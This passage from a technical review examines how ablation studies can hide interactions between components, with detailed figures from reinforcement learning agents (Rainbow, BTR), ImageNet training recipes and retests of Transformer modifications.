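When two components have overlapping benefits, each can look unimportant if it is removed alone. Hessel and colleagues never removed two extensions at once, so their results do not show how Rainbow would perform with neither double Q-learning nor distributional learning.

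Such tests are rare partly because they take so much computing time. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2021) estimate in *Revisiting Rainbow* that convincing evidence for Rainbow takes about 34,200 GPU hours, or 1,425 days, not counting tuning. That covers one version of the agent, run five times on each of 57 games at five days per run. Testing all 64 combinations of six extensions this way would take about 250 GPU years. Testing only the baseline, the full combination, each extension added alone and each removed alone would still take about 55 years.

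Ablations can also hide dependence between components, which shows only when researchers test the same change in more than one setting. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, did this with the size of the replay memory, which later agents had often left at DQN's one million steps. They used a compact version of Rainbow from the open-source library Dopamine. This version adds prioritised replay, multi-step targets, distributional learning and the Adam optimiser to DQN, but omits double Q-learning, dueling and noisy networks.

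Making the memory ten times larger improved the compact Rainbow by a median of 28.7% but improved DQN by only 0.1%. To find out why, Fedus and colleagues separately added each of the four components to DQN and removed each one from Rainbow, then enlarged the memory in every version. Multi-step targets were the only component that let DQN benefit materially from the larger memory when added, and the only one whose removal stopped Rainbow from benefiting.

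The benefit of a larger replay memory therefore depends on multi-step targets. A researcher who tried the larger memory on DQN would have discarded it. Shrinking the memory in Rainbow would have shown a loss in performance, but not that the loss depended on another component. Identifying multi-step targets as that component required both adding and removing components.

The interaction was also hard to predict. Fedus and colleagues found that enlarging the memory did not significantly change the benefit of prioritised replay, even though a larger memory gives the agent more to sift through. Multi-step targets have no theoretical justification when the memory holds the actions of older versions of the agent, and a larger memory holds more of those actions.

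Fedus and colleagues could only partly explain the link between three-step targets and the gains from a larger memory. A three-step target contains more random variation than a one-step target, and a larger, more varied memory may reduce that variation. They tested this by turning off a setting that makes the games randomly repeat the agent's previous action. The gains from a larger memory shrank, as expected, but did not vanish, so something else must contribute.

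Another remedy is to measure each component's effect across many combinations of the others. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) is modelled on Rainbow but studies simulated robot arms that learn by trial and error with the help of recorded demonstrations. It tests methods alone and in combination, then averages each component's effect on performance over all pairs of agents that are identical except for that component.

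Some methods ranked differently when averaged across combinations than when used alone. One offline method (CQL-ρ), which trains a deliberately pessimistic value estimate on the demonstrations before the robot starts to practise, was the fastest pre-training method when used alone. But the only pre-training method that gave consistent gains across the combinations was the simplest, training the agent to imitate the demonstrations. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that the agent must spend practice correcting the pessimistic estimates, and that this delay often outweighs the head start when other methods already speed up learning. Filling the replay memory with demonstrations helped in every setting, although its relative benefit shrank on harder tasks. Bhatt and colleagues used three seeds per agent, so small differences in the ranking are uncertain.

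### The same components in smaller games

Obando-Ceron and Castro asked whether Hessel and colleagues would have reached the same conclusions with experiments that needed less computation. They used four simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or driving an underpowered car up a hill, and five MinAtar games, which are Atari games simplified to a 10 × 10 grid. They added each of the six extensions to DQN one at a time, and removed each from Rainbow in the same way. On the control problems they were able to run each agent 100 times, after 10 runs had left too much uncertainty to draw conclusions.

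The full combination was still the best single choice across these environments, but the importance of each component changed. Distributional learning, which had the largest effect when added to DQN in Atari, sometimes hurt performance when added alone, as in the control problem Acrobot and the game Freeway. Removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved the score, as in MountainCar and Seaquest. But agents needed it to do well in other cases, such as LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing problem.

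Multi-step targets were the most consistently important component of Rainbow, ranking in the top two in every one of the nine environments except Freeway. Prioritised replay was one of the two crucial components in Atari, but its removal was never among the two most damaging in these nine environments. It helped more when added to simpler agents, and Obando-Ceron and Castro rank it as the most important component overall for the pole-balancing task and for Asterix. Removing dueling barely changed the Atari median, but dueling was the most important component in Freeway. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that the value of Rainbow's components other than prioritised replay and multi-step learning depended more strongly on the environment, the implementation and the evaluation method.

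The low-compute experiments also revealed an interaction between the baseline's loss and its optimiser. DQN traditionally uses the RMSProp optimiser with the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less heavily than the squared error does. Obando-Ceron and Castro tried both losses with both optimisers on 60 Atari games. The Huber loss tended to do better with RMSProp, but the squared error did better with Adam, and that pair was the best of the four. Whether the squared error helps therefore depends on the optimiser, and someone who tested it on the original DQN would have rejected it.

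In the small environments, plain DQN with Adam and the squared error loss sometimes beat the full Rainbow agent. The Atari results remain valid, but this suggests that DQN was a weak baseline. Some of the gains in papers that extended it could shrink against a better-tuned version.

### Beyond the Rainbow

Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, repeated the exercise with newer methods and built an agent, BTR, that trains on a desktop computer. It adds six changes to Rainbow:

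- the Impala network, a deeper image-processing network that replaces DQN's three convolutional layers
- adaptive max-pooling, which shrinks that network's output to a 6 × 6 grid
- spectral normalisation, which limits how far a layer can amplify its input
- implicit quantile networks, a distributional method with no fixed range of returns
- Munchausen learning, which adds a term to the reward based on how likely the agent was to choose its action
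- vectorisation, which plays 64 copies of a game in parallel and trains on larger batches

Clark and colleagues removed two of Rainbow's six parts. They replaced the older distributional method with implicit quantile networks, which do the same job. Munchausen learning made double Q-learning unnecessary because it averages over the possible next actions instead of taking the highest value, which is the step double Q-learning corrects. They kept the other four parts. Dueling made no significant difference in a quick test on one game, but they kept it partly for continuity with Rainbow.

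BTR had an interquartile mean score of 7.4 across 60 games, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow. This measure averages the scores left after dropping the top and bottom quarters, on a scale where 1 is human level. BTR equalled or beat human experts in 52 of the games. It trained for 200 million frames in less than 12 hours, while Rainbow took 35.

BTR's roughly fourfold advantage over Rainbow depends on which version of Rainbow is the baseline. The game scores behind Rainbow's 1.9 closely match those of the compact Dopamine version, which lacks three of the six extensions. Clark and colleagues report scores for both versions on a subset of five games. The compact version scores 1.27, the full version 3.58 and BTR 7.74, so BTR's advantage is 6.1× over the compact version and 2.2× over the full one. Differences in test conditions may also affect these ratios. For example, Hessel and colleagues treated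 each lost life as the end of a game, and Clark and colleagues did not.

### One large change or many small ones

Impala appears to be the dominant component in BTR's ablations. BTR scored 142% higher on the five games with the Impala network than without it, and the other changes generally mattered less. Applying that figure directly to BTR's score of 7.7 gives about 3.2 without Impala. Yet Rainbow with Impala and none of the other changes reached 6.3. These scores allow a rough two-by-two test of Impala against the other changes combined, once with each version of Rainbow as the baseline.

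| Interquartile mean on five games | Compact Rainbow as baseline | Full Rainbow as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.27 | 3.58 |
| Baseline with Impala | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| All other changes, without Impala | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| All changes (BTR) | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Total predicted from the separate gains | 12.6× | 1.6× |
| Measured total | 6.1× | 2.2× |

The two columns use the same four agents but lead to opposite conclusions about stacking. Only one can be right, depending on which version of Rainbow was the baseline that received the Impala network. In the compact column, the total predicted from the separate gains is twice the measured total, so Impala and the other changes overlap. In the full column, the predicted total is less than the measured total, so the other changes depend on Impala and add nothing without it.

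Impala accounts for most of the gain in both columns. When added first, it provides 78% of the rise in score over the compact Rainbow and 65% of the rise over the full one. When added last, it provides 70% and slightly more than 100%, respectively. In either order, the other changes together contribute no more than about a third of the total improvement. They include five named methods and several new settings, such as a higher learning rate and a longer planning horizon.

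The score understates the value of max-pooling and vectorisation, which were not meant to raise it. Both lower the score slightly, but max-pooling removes 77% of the model's parameters, and training takes more than four times as long without vectorisation. Comparing 6.3 with 7.7 leaves out these savings. On Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, BTR beat a Rainbow agent with a larger Impala network and took 8 hours instead of 41. Measured by score per hour, the smaller changes are worth much more than the five-game comparison suggests.

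The effects of some smaller components also seem to depend on one another. In the game Phoenix, Clark and colleagues found that a single training update changed the agent's preferred action in 3.8% of situations for the full BTR agent, 11.0% without Munchausen learning and 0.5% without implicit quantile networks. Munchausen learning therefore reduces these changes, while implicit quantile networks increase them. Clark and colleagues suggest that the combination keeps the changes at a level that does no harm and may help exploration. Removing either method cut the Phoenix score from 330,000 to about 185,000.

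The five-game average is a fragile measure of such effects. With five games, the interquartile mean is the average of the middle three scores. One of BTR's middle three is Double Dunk, a basketball game in which random play loses by 19 points and the human reference loses by 16. Because that gap is so small, BTR's win by 23 points counts as 14 times human level and accounts for 60% of its 7.7 average. The full Rainbow only drew at Double Dunk, while the compact version won by 22 points. Clark and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, since the full version relied on noisy networks alone and the compact version used random actions. They therefore gave BTR both methods for the first half of training, even though adding random actions had hurt it in two other games.

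Clark and colleagues also tested candidate changes with single runs on three of the five games they later used for the ablations. Choosing changes this way can inflate the results on those games, but the bias was probably small, since BTR scored almost as well on all 60 games (7.4) as on the five (7.7). The combination could still be improved. After the main experiments, they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and the five-game score rose from 7.7 to 8.2 over three seeds.

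## Adding one change at a time in image classification

Hessel and colleagues built a finished agent and removed parts from it, whereas researchers in image classification mostly took an old network, added published changes one after another and recorded the accuracy at each step. The best-known studies of this kind date from 2018 to 2021 and use ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy below means the share of 50,000 validation photographs that the network labels correctly with its first guess. The usual starting point is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 made mostly of convolutions, which are small filters that slide over the image.

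Researchers still use recipes like this. *Procedural Core* (2026) trains for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with AdamW and four regularisers that were common by 2021, and *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) uses a 300-epoch recipe from 2022 for every model in its main comparison.

### Bag of Tricks

He, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, collected about a dozen changes that other papers had mentioned only as implementation details, or that appeared only in source code. They added them to ResNet-50 in this order:

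| Step | Accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.87 | |
| Larger batches, 16-bit arithmetic and supporting changes | 76.21 | +0.34 |
| ResNet-B | 76.66 | +0.45 |
| ResNet-C | 76.87 | +0.21 |
| ResNet-D | 77.16 | +0.29 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 77.91 | +0.75 |
| Label smoothing | 78.31 | +0.40 |
| Mixup, with 200 epochs instead of 120 | 79.15 | +0.84 |
| Distillation | 79.29 | +0.14 |

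The first step mainly speeds up training. It uses batches of 1,024 images instead of 256 and 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, which cuts the time per epoch from 13.3 minutes to 4.4. ResNet-B and ResNet-D change the layers that shrink the image so that they no longer discard three quarters of their input, and ResNet-C replaces one large filter with three small ones. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly instead of dividing it by ten every 30 epochs. Label smoothing trains the network to give the right class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, which discourages overconfidence. Mixup trains it on weighted averages of two images and their labels. In distillation, the network also learns to match the outputs of a larger one, here a 152-layer ResNet.

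Together, the changes add 3.42 points, including 0.95 from the network changes and 2.13 from the last four training changes. He and colleagues' headline gain is larger, from 75.3% to 79.29%, because they measure it from the accuracy in an earlier paper, which was 0.57 points below their own baseline.

Several of the gains are small enough to be partly due to chance. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained a ResNet-50 recipe with 100 seeds and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If He and colleagues' runs were equally noisy, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, as large as the gain from distillation.

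He and colleagues also ran part of the sequence at both batch sizes. The supporting changes include a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and two adjustments, to initial values and weight decay. Together with 16-bit arithmetic, these changes raised accuracy by 0.28 points with batches of 256 and by 1.04 points with batches of 1,024. The gain was larger at 1,024 because the changes mostly recovered accuracy that had been lost by using larger batches.

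The last two steps, distillation and mixup, probably overlap. Starting from 78.31%, distillation alone added 0.36 points and mixup alone added 0.84, a sum of 1.20, but together they added 0.98. Some overlap is plausible because both replace hard labels with softer ones. However, the 0.22-point shortfall is only about one standard deviation of the noise in an estimate of this interaction, and the mixup runs were also longer.

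Distillation lowered the accuracy of two other networks. Inception-V3, an older Google network, lost 0.43 points when mixup was already in place, and MobileNet, a small network for phones, lost 0.77. He et al. suggest that the ResNet teacher's predictions were too different from those of networks in other families.

Whether the changes stacked also depended on the task. They stacked well on ImageNet, and when He and colleagues used the trained ResNets as starting points for object detection, the score rose at every step, from 77.5 to 81.3. In semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, the score peaked at 39.3 after the cosine schedule was added and ended at 38.4. The researchers suspect that label smoothing, distillation and mixup blur information about individual pixels.

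### Two modules for one job

Lee, Won and colleagues (2020) extended He and colleagues' recipe in *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network*. Their changes raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.3% to 82.78% but slowed the network from 536 to 312 images per second.

Two of the modules tested, squeeze-and-excitation and selective kernels, let a network emphasise some of its channels (the separate feature maps inside a layer) over others. Squeeze-and-excitation added 1.10 points to ResNet-50 and selective kernels added 1.62. Together they added only 1.20 points, which is 0.42 less than selective kernels alone and well below the 2.72 they would have added if their gains summed. Selective kernels did combine well with ResNet-D, which changes a different part of the network. They added 1.46 points there, close to the 1.62 they added alone,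 although the two tests used slightly different baselines.

Two other steps make sense only together. BigLittleNet splits the network into a full-sized branch that works at low image resolution and a smaller branch that works at the usual resolution. Adding it raised speed from 359 to 445 images per second but cut accuracy from 78.83% to 78.26%, so it would look like a failure if only accuracy were recorded. Lee and colleagues then used the extra speed to process larger input images, which brought speed back to 359 and raised accuracy to 79.27%. Together, the two steps gained 0.44 points with no loss of speed.

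A clash like the one between squeeze-and-excitation and selective kernels was recently found in Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, tested LayerScale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned factor, and SwiGLU, whose gate also suppresses some channels. A base-sized model with neither reached 83.86% accuracy. Adding SwiGLU alone raised this to 83.94% and adding LayerScale alone raised it to 84.16%, but adding both lowered it to 83.70%. An image-generation test showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues believe that the two mechanisms together switch off too many channels. They left SwiGLU out, and their final model of this size reached 84.2%, compared with 83.8% for the earlier DeiT III.

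### Revisiting ResNets, row by row

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, asked how much of the progress on ImageNet came from new architectures and how much from better training. They started from ResNet-200, a 200-layer ResNet, and added one change at a time. Each result is the average of two runs.

| Step | Change | Accuracy after the step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-200, 90 epochs | | 79.0 |
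| Cosine learning-rate schedule | +0.3 | 79.3 |
| 350 epochs | −0.5 | 78.8 |
| Averaged parameters | +0.3 | 79.1 |
| Label smoothing | +1.3 | 80.4 |
| Stochastic depth | +0.2 | 80.6 |
| RandAugment | +0.4 | 81.0 |
| Dropout | −0.3 | 80.7 |
| Lower weight decay | +1.5 | 82.2 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | +0.7 | 82.9 |
| ResNet-D | +0.5 | 83.4 |

The first eight changes affect only training and add 3.2 points, about three quarters of the total gain of 4.4. The last two change the network and add 1.2.

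The cosine schedule raises accuracy slightly. Training nearly four times as long then lowers it by half a point, because the network has time to overfit and too little regularisation to prevent it. Using a running average of the parameters over recent training steps at test time, instead of their final values, recovers 0.3 points. Of the three regularisers added next, label smoothing raises accuracy by 1.3 points, stochastic depth by 0.2, and RandAugment, which applies random shifts, shears and colour distortions to the training images, by 0.4. Dropout in the last layer then lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, but reducing weight decay raises it by more than that.

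Bello and colleagues say that the longer schedule becomes useful once the regularisers are in place. In their step-by-step results, however, it appears as a 0.5-point drop in accuracy, and any later benefit from it is counted as part of the regularisers' gains. Training with the full recipe for 90 epochs instead of 350 would show how much the longer schedule adds.

Longer training needs regularisers, and Wightman and colleagues provide evidence that at least some regularisers also need longer training. When they varied stochastic depth in three ResNet-50 recipes, it raised accuracy by 0.44 points in the 600-epoch recipe and 0.06 in the 300-epoch one, but lowered it by 0.49 in the 100-epoch one.

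### Who gets the credit for lower weight decay

The largest gain from a single change, 1.5 points, comes from lowering weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.00004. Weight decay is a regulariser, and a network that already has four others needs less of it. Bello and colleagues tested this by training the same networks at both values with different sets of regularisers. They measured accuracy on images held out from the training set, where scores are higher than on the validation images.

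| Network and regularisers | Change from lowering weight decay | Accuracy at 0.0001 (%) | Accuracy at 0.00004 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | −1.0 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and label smoothing | −0.1 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-50, the same with dropout | +0.5 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| ResNet-200, none | −0.8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| ResNet-200, RandAugment and label smoothing | −0.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
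| ResNet-200, the same with stochastic depth and dropout | +0.2 | 85.3 | 85.5 |

Lowering weight decay harms a network without other regularisers but helps one with several. The effect of dropout, in turn, depends on weight decay. In ResNet-50, adding dropout to RandAugment and label smoothing lowered accuracy by 0.2 points at the higher weight decay and raised it by 0.4 at the lower one. In ResNet-200, stochastic depth and dropout together added only 0.1 points at the higher weight decay and 0.6 at the lower one.

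The ResNet-50 rows also show how testing one change at a time can miss a useful combination. The recipe reaches 82.4% with RandAugment and label smoothing. Adding dropout alone reduces accuracy to 82.2%, and lowering weight decay alone reduces it to 82.3%, but making both changes raises it to 82.7%. Bello and colleagues found this combination because they kept dropout in the recipe even though it had lowered accuracy.

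As in any ladder, the credit depends on the order. Here are the same three changes to ResNet-50, added in two different orders:

| Change | Gain if weight decay comes last | Gain if weight decay comes first |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment and label smoothing | +2.7 | +3.6 |
| Dropout | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Lower weight decay | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | +3.0 | +3.0 |

When the changes are added in the first order, lower weight decay appears to help and dropout appears to hurt, but in the second order dropout helps and lower weight decay hurts more than any other change. The 1.5-point gain from lowering weight decay in the ResNet-200 ladder is likewise partly due to the regularisers added before it. Without them, lowering weight decay would probably have reduced accuracy.

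The size of that gain is also uncertain. With all four regularisers in ResNet-200, lowering weight decay added 1.5 points in the ladder but only 0.2 in the test on held-out images. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, so the two set-ups probably differed in some other way that affected the result.

Bello and colleagues also added changes one at a time to a ResNet-50 that classifies short video clips. Dropout came first and raised accuracy by 1.0 point. Lower weight decay came after three regularisers and added 0.2 points. They extended training only after that, which added 0.1 points, whereas on ImageNet it had lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. The task, network and training length all differ between the two experiments, so the order of changes is only one possible reason for the different results. Still, a change's gain in one experiment may not carry over to another.

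### Retuning old networks

If most of the gain comes from training, comparing a new network trained with a new recipe to an old network trained with an old one says little about the networks. Wightman and colleagues describe accuracy as a function of three things:

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

Here A is the architecture, T is the training recipe and N is the noise, including the luck of choosing the best of many settings. A fair comparison of two architectures would train each with its own best recipe. That would take too much computation, so most papers compare their results with older published ones, or at best train both networks with a single recipe.

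Wightman and colleagues left ResNet-50 unchanged and retuned everything else for three training lengths. Accuracy reached 78.1% with their 100-epoch recipe (A3), 79.8% with the 300-epoch recipe (A2) and 80.4% with the 600-epoch recipe (A1). The original recipe had given 75.3%, so changing only the training raised the 2015 network's accuracy by up to about five points.

They then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer of similar size. They tuned a 300-epoch recipe for each, A2 for ResNet-50 and T2 for DeiT-S, and trained both networks with both recipes.

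| Network | Recipe A2 | Recipe T2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.2 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 80.4 |

ResNet-50 is 0.3 points more accurate than DeiT-S when both are trained with the A2 recipe, but DeiT-S is 1.2 points more accurate when both are trained with T2. Switching from A2 to T2 lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 points and raises DeiT-S's by 0.8, so training both networks with the same recipe doesn't make the comparison fair. When each network is trained with its own best recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of 10,000 test images, DeiT-S was more accurate with both recipes, though its 0.2-point lead under A2 is within the noise.

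An architectural improvement can also lose its value when the recipe changes. Wightman and colleagues used their three recipes to train many older networks, including SE-ResNet-50, which adds squeeze-and-excitation to ResNet-50.

| Recipe | ResNet-50 | SE-ResNet-50 | Gain from the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier published results | 76.1 | 76.7 | +0.6 |
| A3, 100 epochs | 78.1 | 77.0 | −1.1 |
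| A2, 300 epochs | 79.8 | 80.1 | +0.3 |
| A1, 600 epochs | 80.4 | 80.0 | −0.4 |

Squeeze-and-excitation raised accuracy in two rows and lowered it in two. ResNet-D added between 0.3 and 0.6 points with each recipe. The comparison favours plain ResNet-50, because Wightman and colleagues tuned the recipes for that network and not for the others. Some newer networks did much worse with these recipes than with their own. EfficientNetV2-M, for example, reached 80.6% with A1, compared with 84.8% with its usual recipe. Squeeze-and-excitation might recover its gain with a recipe tuned for it. When Bello and colleagues introduced changes one at a time, it still added 0.7 points to a larger network after all the training changes.

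The value of label smoothing also varied from recipe to recipe. It added 0.40 points of accuracy for He and colleagues and 1.3 for Bello and colleagues. In Wightman and colleagues' A2 recipe, which already includes mixup and several other kinds of augmentation, it lowered accuracy by 0.27 points, and in their longer A1 recipe it added 0.16. The last two figures come from a single seed, but the 0.27-point drop is about twice the noise in the difference between two runs. Label smoothing may overlap with mixup, which also softens the labels.

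Wightman and colleagues could not ablate the optimiser fairly, because changing it meant readjusting several other settings. They used LAMB, an optimiser designed for large batches, partly because they struggled to make SGD converge with binary cross-entropy, their chosen loss. This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so an image that mixes a dog and a cat can count fully as both. It beat the usual cross-entropy loss by 0.67 points with the weight decay of the A2 recipe, and by 0.54 points when cross-entropy used the best weight decay they tried for it.

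### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup blends two whole images. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label in proportion to the areas. Chen, Sinha and Kyrillidis (2020), in *StackMix*, tested whether the two work together by feeding the output of one into the other. They also tested their own method, StackMix, which places two images next to each other in one larger input and gives each image half of the label. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

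| Method | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 24.10 | 7.65 |
| Mixup | 23.28 | 6.51 |
| CutMix | 23.48 | 6.74 |
| Mixup, then CutMix | 35.70 | 6.93 |
| CutMix, then mixup | 33.99 | 7.05 |
| StackMix | 23.26 | 7.51 |
| Mixup, then StackMix | 22.08 | 6.40 |
| CutMix, then StackMix | 22.68 | 6.27 |

On ImageNet, mixup and CutMix each cut the error by less than a percentage point, but chaining them raised it by about 10 points or more. Chen and colleagues tested seven pairs of network and dataset. Chaining did worse than either method alone in all seven, and worse than standard augmentation in six. It beat standard augmentation only with the small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes.

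StackMix combined well with both mixup and CutMix. If the ImageNet gains from StackMix and mixup simply added up, the error would be 22.44%, and the measured error was 22.08%. For StackMix and CutMix, adding the gains would give 22.64%, and the measured error was 22.68%. Adding StackMix to mixup or CutMix lowered the error in all seven pairs. Adding it to AugMix, another augmentation method, lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 23.37% to 21.81%.

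But all of StackMix's gain on ImageNet may come from using a larger input with two views, rather than from mixing different images. As a control, Chen and colleagues stacked each image with a second copy of itself, cropped and flipped separately. This gave an ImageNet error of 23.28%, almost the same as StackMix's 23.26%. On the other datasets, the control helped little or not at all. StackMix's accuracy gains also require more computation per input, because each input contains two images.

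Despite these results, Wightman and colleagues use both mixup and CutMix in their recipes. They avoid the interference by applying only one of the two to each batch. The interference Chen and colleagues measured therefore comes from applying both to the same image, probably because the image becomes too distorted to learn from.

### Combining speed-ups

Accuracy results from adding one change at a time leave out training time, which matters if the aim is to train the same model faster. The 3.1× and 3× speed-ups that Stanford DAWN asked about came from minimal-effort backpropagation, which computes only the largest parts of the gradient, and 8-bit arithmetic, respectively. Multiplied together, they would give 9.3×, slightly more than the 8.6× needed to cut an hour to seven minutes, but the group never tested that pair. In the ResNet-110 test that reached 1.62× instead of 5×, the four processors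 gave a speed-up of only about 1.3× if stochastic depth gave its full 1.25×.

*DAWNBench* (Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues, 2017), the workshop paper behind that test, reports that combining optimisations could give both smaller speed-ups and less accurate models. The benchmark therefore measured the time to reach a fixed accuracy rather than images processed per second, which can rise while the network learns less from each image. Stanford DAWN stopped taking entries in March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark it had helped to create.

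*Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* describes a more successful attempt to combine speed-ups. MosaicML, a company that made training software, first tuned each method separately on a ResNet-50 baseline. It then trained models with different sets of methods for 90 epochs and kept the set that matched the baseline's accuracy fastest. MosaicML produced three recipes by adding and removing methods at shorter and longer training lengths.

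| Recipe | Epochs | Accuracy (%) | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Under 60 | 75–78.1 | Binary cross-entropy, label smoothing, averaged parameters, smoother downsampling, images that start small and grow, a faster data loader |
| Medium | 60–240 | 78.1–79.5 | The same, with mixup and sharpness-aware minimisation |
| Hot | 240 or more | 79.5–81 | Most of the above, with RandAugment, stochastic depth and random deletion of pixel rows and columns, but without the faster loader |

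The Mild recipe reached 76.6% accuracy in 25.3 minutes on eight graphics processors, 7.1 times as fast as the baseline, which took 180 minutes. This target exaggerates the speed-up because the baseline levels off at 76.7% however long it trains, and it gains the last few tenths of a point slowly. The baseline can't reach higher targets, so for those MosaicML compared its recipes with the well-tuned ones of Wightman and colleagues. Against these, the combined methods were about 2 to 2.5 times as fast. Mild was 2.5 times as fast as A3 to 78.1%, and Hot reached 79.9% in 255 minutes, while A2 took 501 minutes to reach 79.8%.

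These figures show that a group can find methods that work well together, but because they are totals, they don't show whether the separate speed-ups multiply. The tests of individual methods point to several interactions.

Regularisation was the main difference between the recipes. In more than 500 training runs without RandAugment, ResNet-50 never exceeded 79.87% accuracy, whatever the combination of methods or length of training. But RandAugment slowed training by 18% because it adds work for the CPU, which prepares the images, and short runs gained too little from it to justify the slowdown. In runs of 30 epochs, mixup and label smoothing together gave 75.91%, slightly worse than mixup alone, at 76.04%. MosaicML gives two figures for label smoothing alone, 76.33% in the text and 76.03% in a table. If the lower figure is right, the differences are about as large as the variation between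 random seeds, and the evidence that the two methods interfere is weak.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes an extra gradient, showed a similar but weaker dependence on training length. The Hot recipe reached 79.86% after 180 epochs whether it used the method every fifth or every tenth step. After 450 epochs, it reached 80.78% with the more frequent use and 80.69% with the less frequent, a difference that could be noise. Bello and colleagues found a larger reversal in how best to use extra computation in a ResNet. Widening the network worked better in 10-epoch runs, but deepening it worked much better in 350-epoch runs.

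Binary cross-entropy worked well for MosaicML only after two further changes. PyTorch's standard version averages the loss over all 1,000 classes as well as over the images, which makes it too small to learn from at ordinary learning rates, so MosaicML summed the loss over the classes and averaged only over the images. It also changed the network's starting values. With the default starting values, a Medium prototype trained for 36 epochs reached 75.91% accuracy, below the 76.29% from ordinary cross-entropy. When the network instead started by giving each class a probability of about one in a thousand, binary cross-entropy reached 76.75%. MosaicML used SGD throughout, so poor starting values may also explain part of the trouble that Wightman and colleagues had in combining SGD with binary cross-entropy.

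How much a combination helped also depended on the computer. MosaicML ran its recipes on two cloud machines, one from Amazon and one from Oracle, each with eight GPUs of the same type. The Amazon machine processed images at 97% of the Oracle machine's speed with the Mild recipe, but at only 64% with the Hot recipe, which prepares its images much more elaborately.

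## Retesting published language model changes against a common baseline

As in image classification, a weak baseline can exaggerate the gain from a change to a language model. Two published gains can stack only if each also appears against a well-tuned baseline. Several groups have retested published changes to check this and found that most of the gains were smaller than reported or absent.

### One recipe for every change

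Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, investigated why model builders had adopted so few of the proposed changes to the Transformer. They rebuilt the changes in one codebase, Google's Mesh TensorFlow, and compared 51 variants with a baseline model of 223 million parameters. The variants ranged from new activation functions to complete redesigns. Nearly all used the baseline's hyperparameters, and most had about as many parameters or operations. The researchers trained each variant on 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on three language tasks. In a separate run, they trained each variant to translate English into German.

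Fifteen of the 51 variants finished the first stage with a lower loss than the baseline, and only eight of those were more than 0.02 nats lower. For comparison, the baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 nats across five short runs.

| Variant | Final loss (nats) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 4.9× the parameters |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 2.9× the parameters |
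| SwiGLU | 1.789 | None |
| GeGLU | 1.792 | None |
| LiGLU | 1.798 | None |
| Product key memory | 1.798 | 1.9× the parameters, and 14× slower in this codebase |
| ReGLU | 1.803 | None |
| GLU | 1.814 | None |

Even these eight can't all go into one model. Five are gated activation functions, which are alternatives for the same place in the network. The Switch Transformer and the mixture of experts both replace the feed-forward layer with many specialised sub-networks, and each token uses only a few of them. So a developer could combine at most three of the eight: one activation function, one kind of expert layer and the product key memory.

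Narang and colleagues found that most of the changes that helped were minor, increased the model's size or running time, or were developed in the codebase used for the retests. The last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the code that papers do not describe. Errors in reimplementing the changes are a less likely explanation, because Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied said the versions were correct.

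In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. They trained 19 variants with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each, using one AdamW recipe, and compared their average accuracy on 12 language tests. (Their count of 20 includes the baseline.) The baseline averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points across three seeds. Seven variants scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, six scored lower and six scored higher.

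Some of those six successes could be luck. Even if none of the 19 changes had any effect, testing each with a 5% false positive rate would give a 62% chance of at least one false positive, assuming independent tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons. Only two changes passed. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, added 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the network's normalisation layers, added 0.7. In a larger model with 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm's training broke down with all three seeds. Softpick still beat the baseline, but five other variants now scored higher than Softpick.

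The retest also found failures that were hard to see from loss alone. Replacing the usual attention weights with sigmoid functions raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy by 16 points. A ladder that records only loss could keep such a change because it looks nearly harmless.

### How a weak baseline creates a gain

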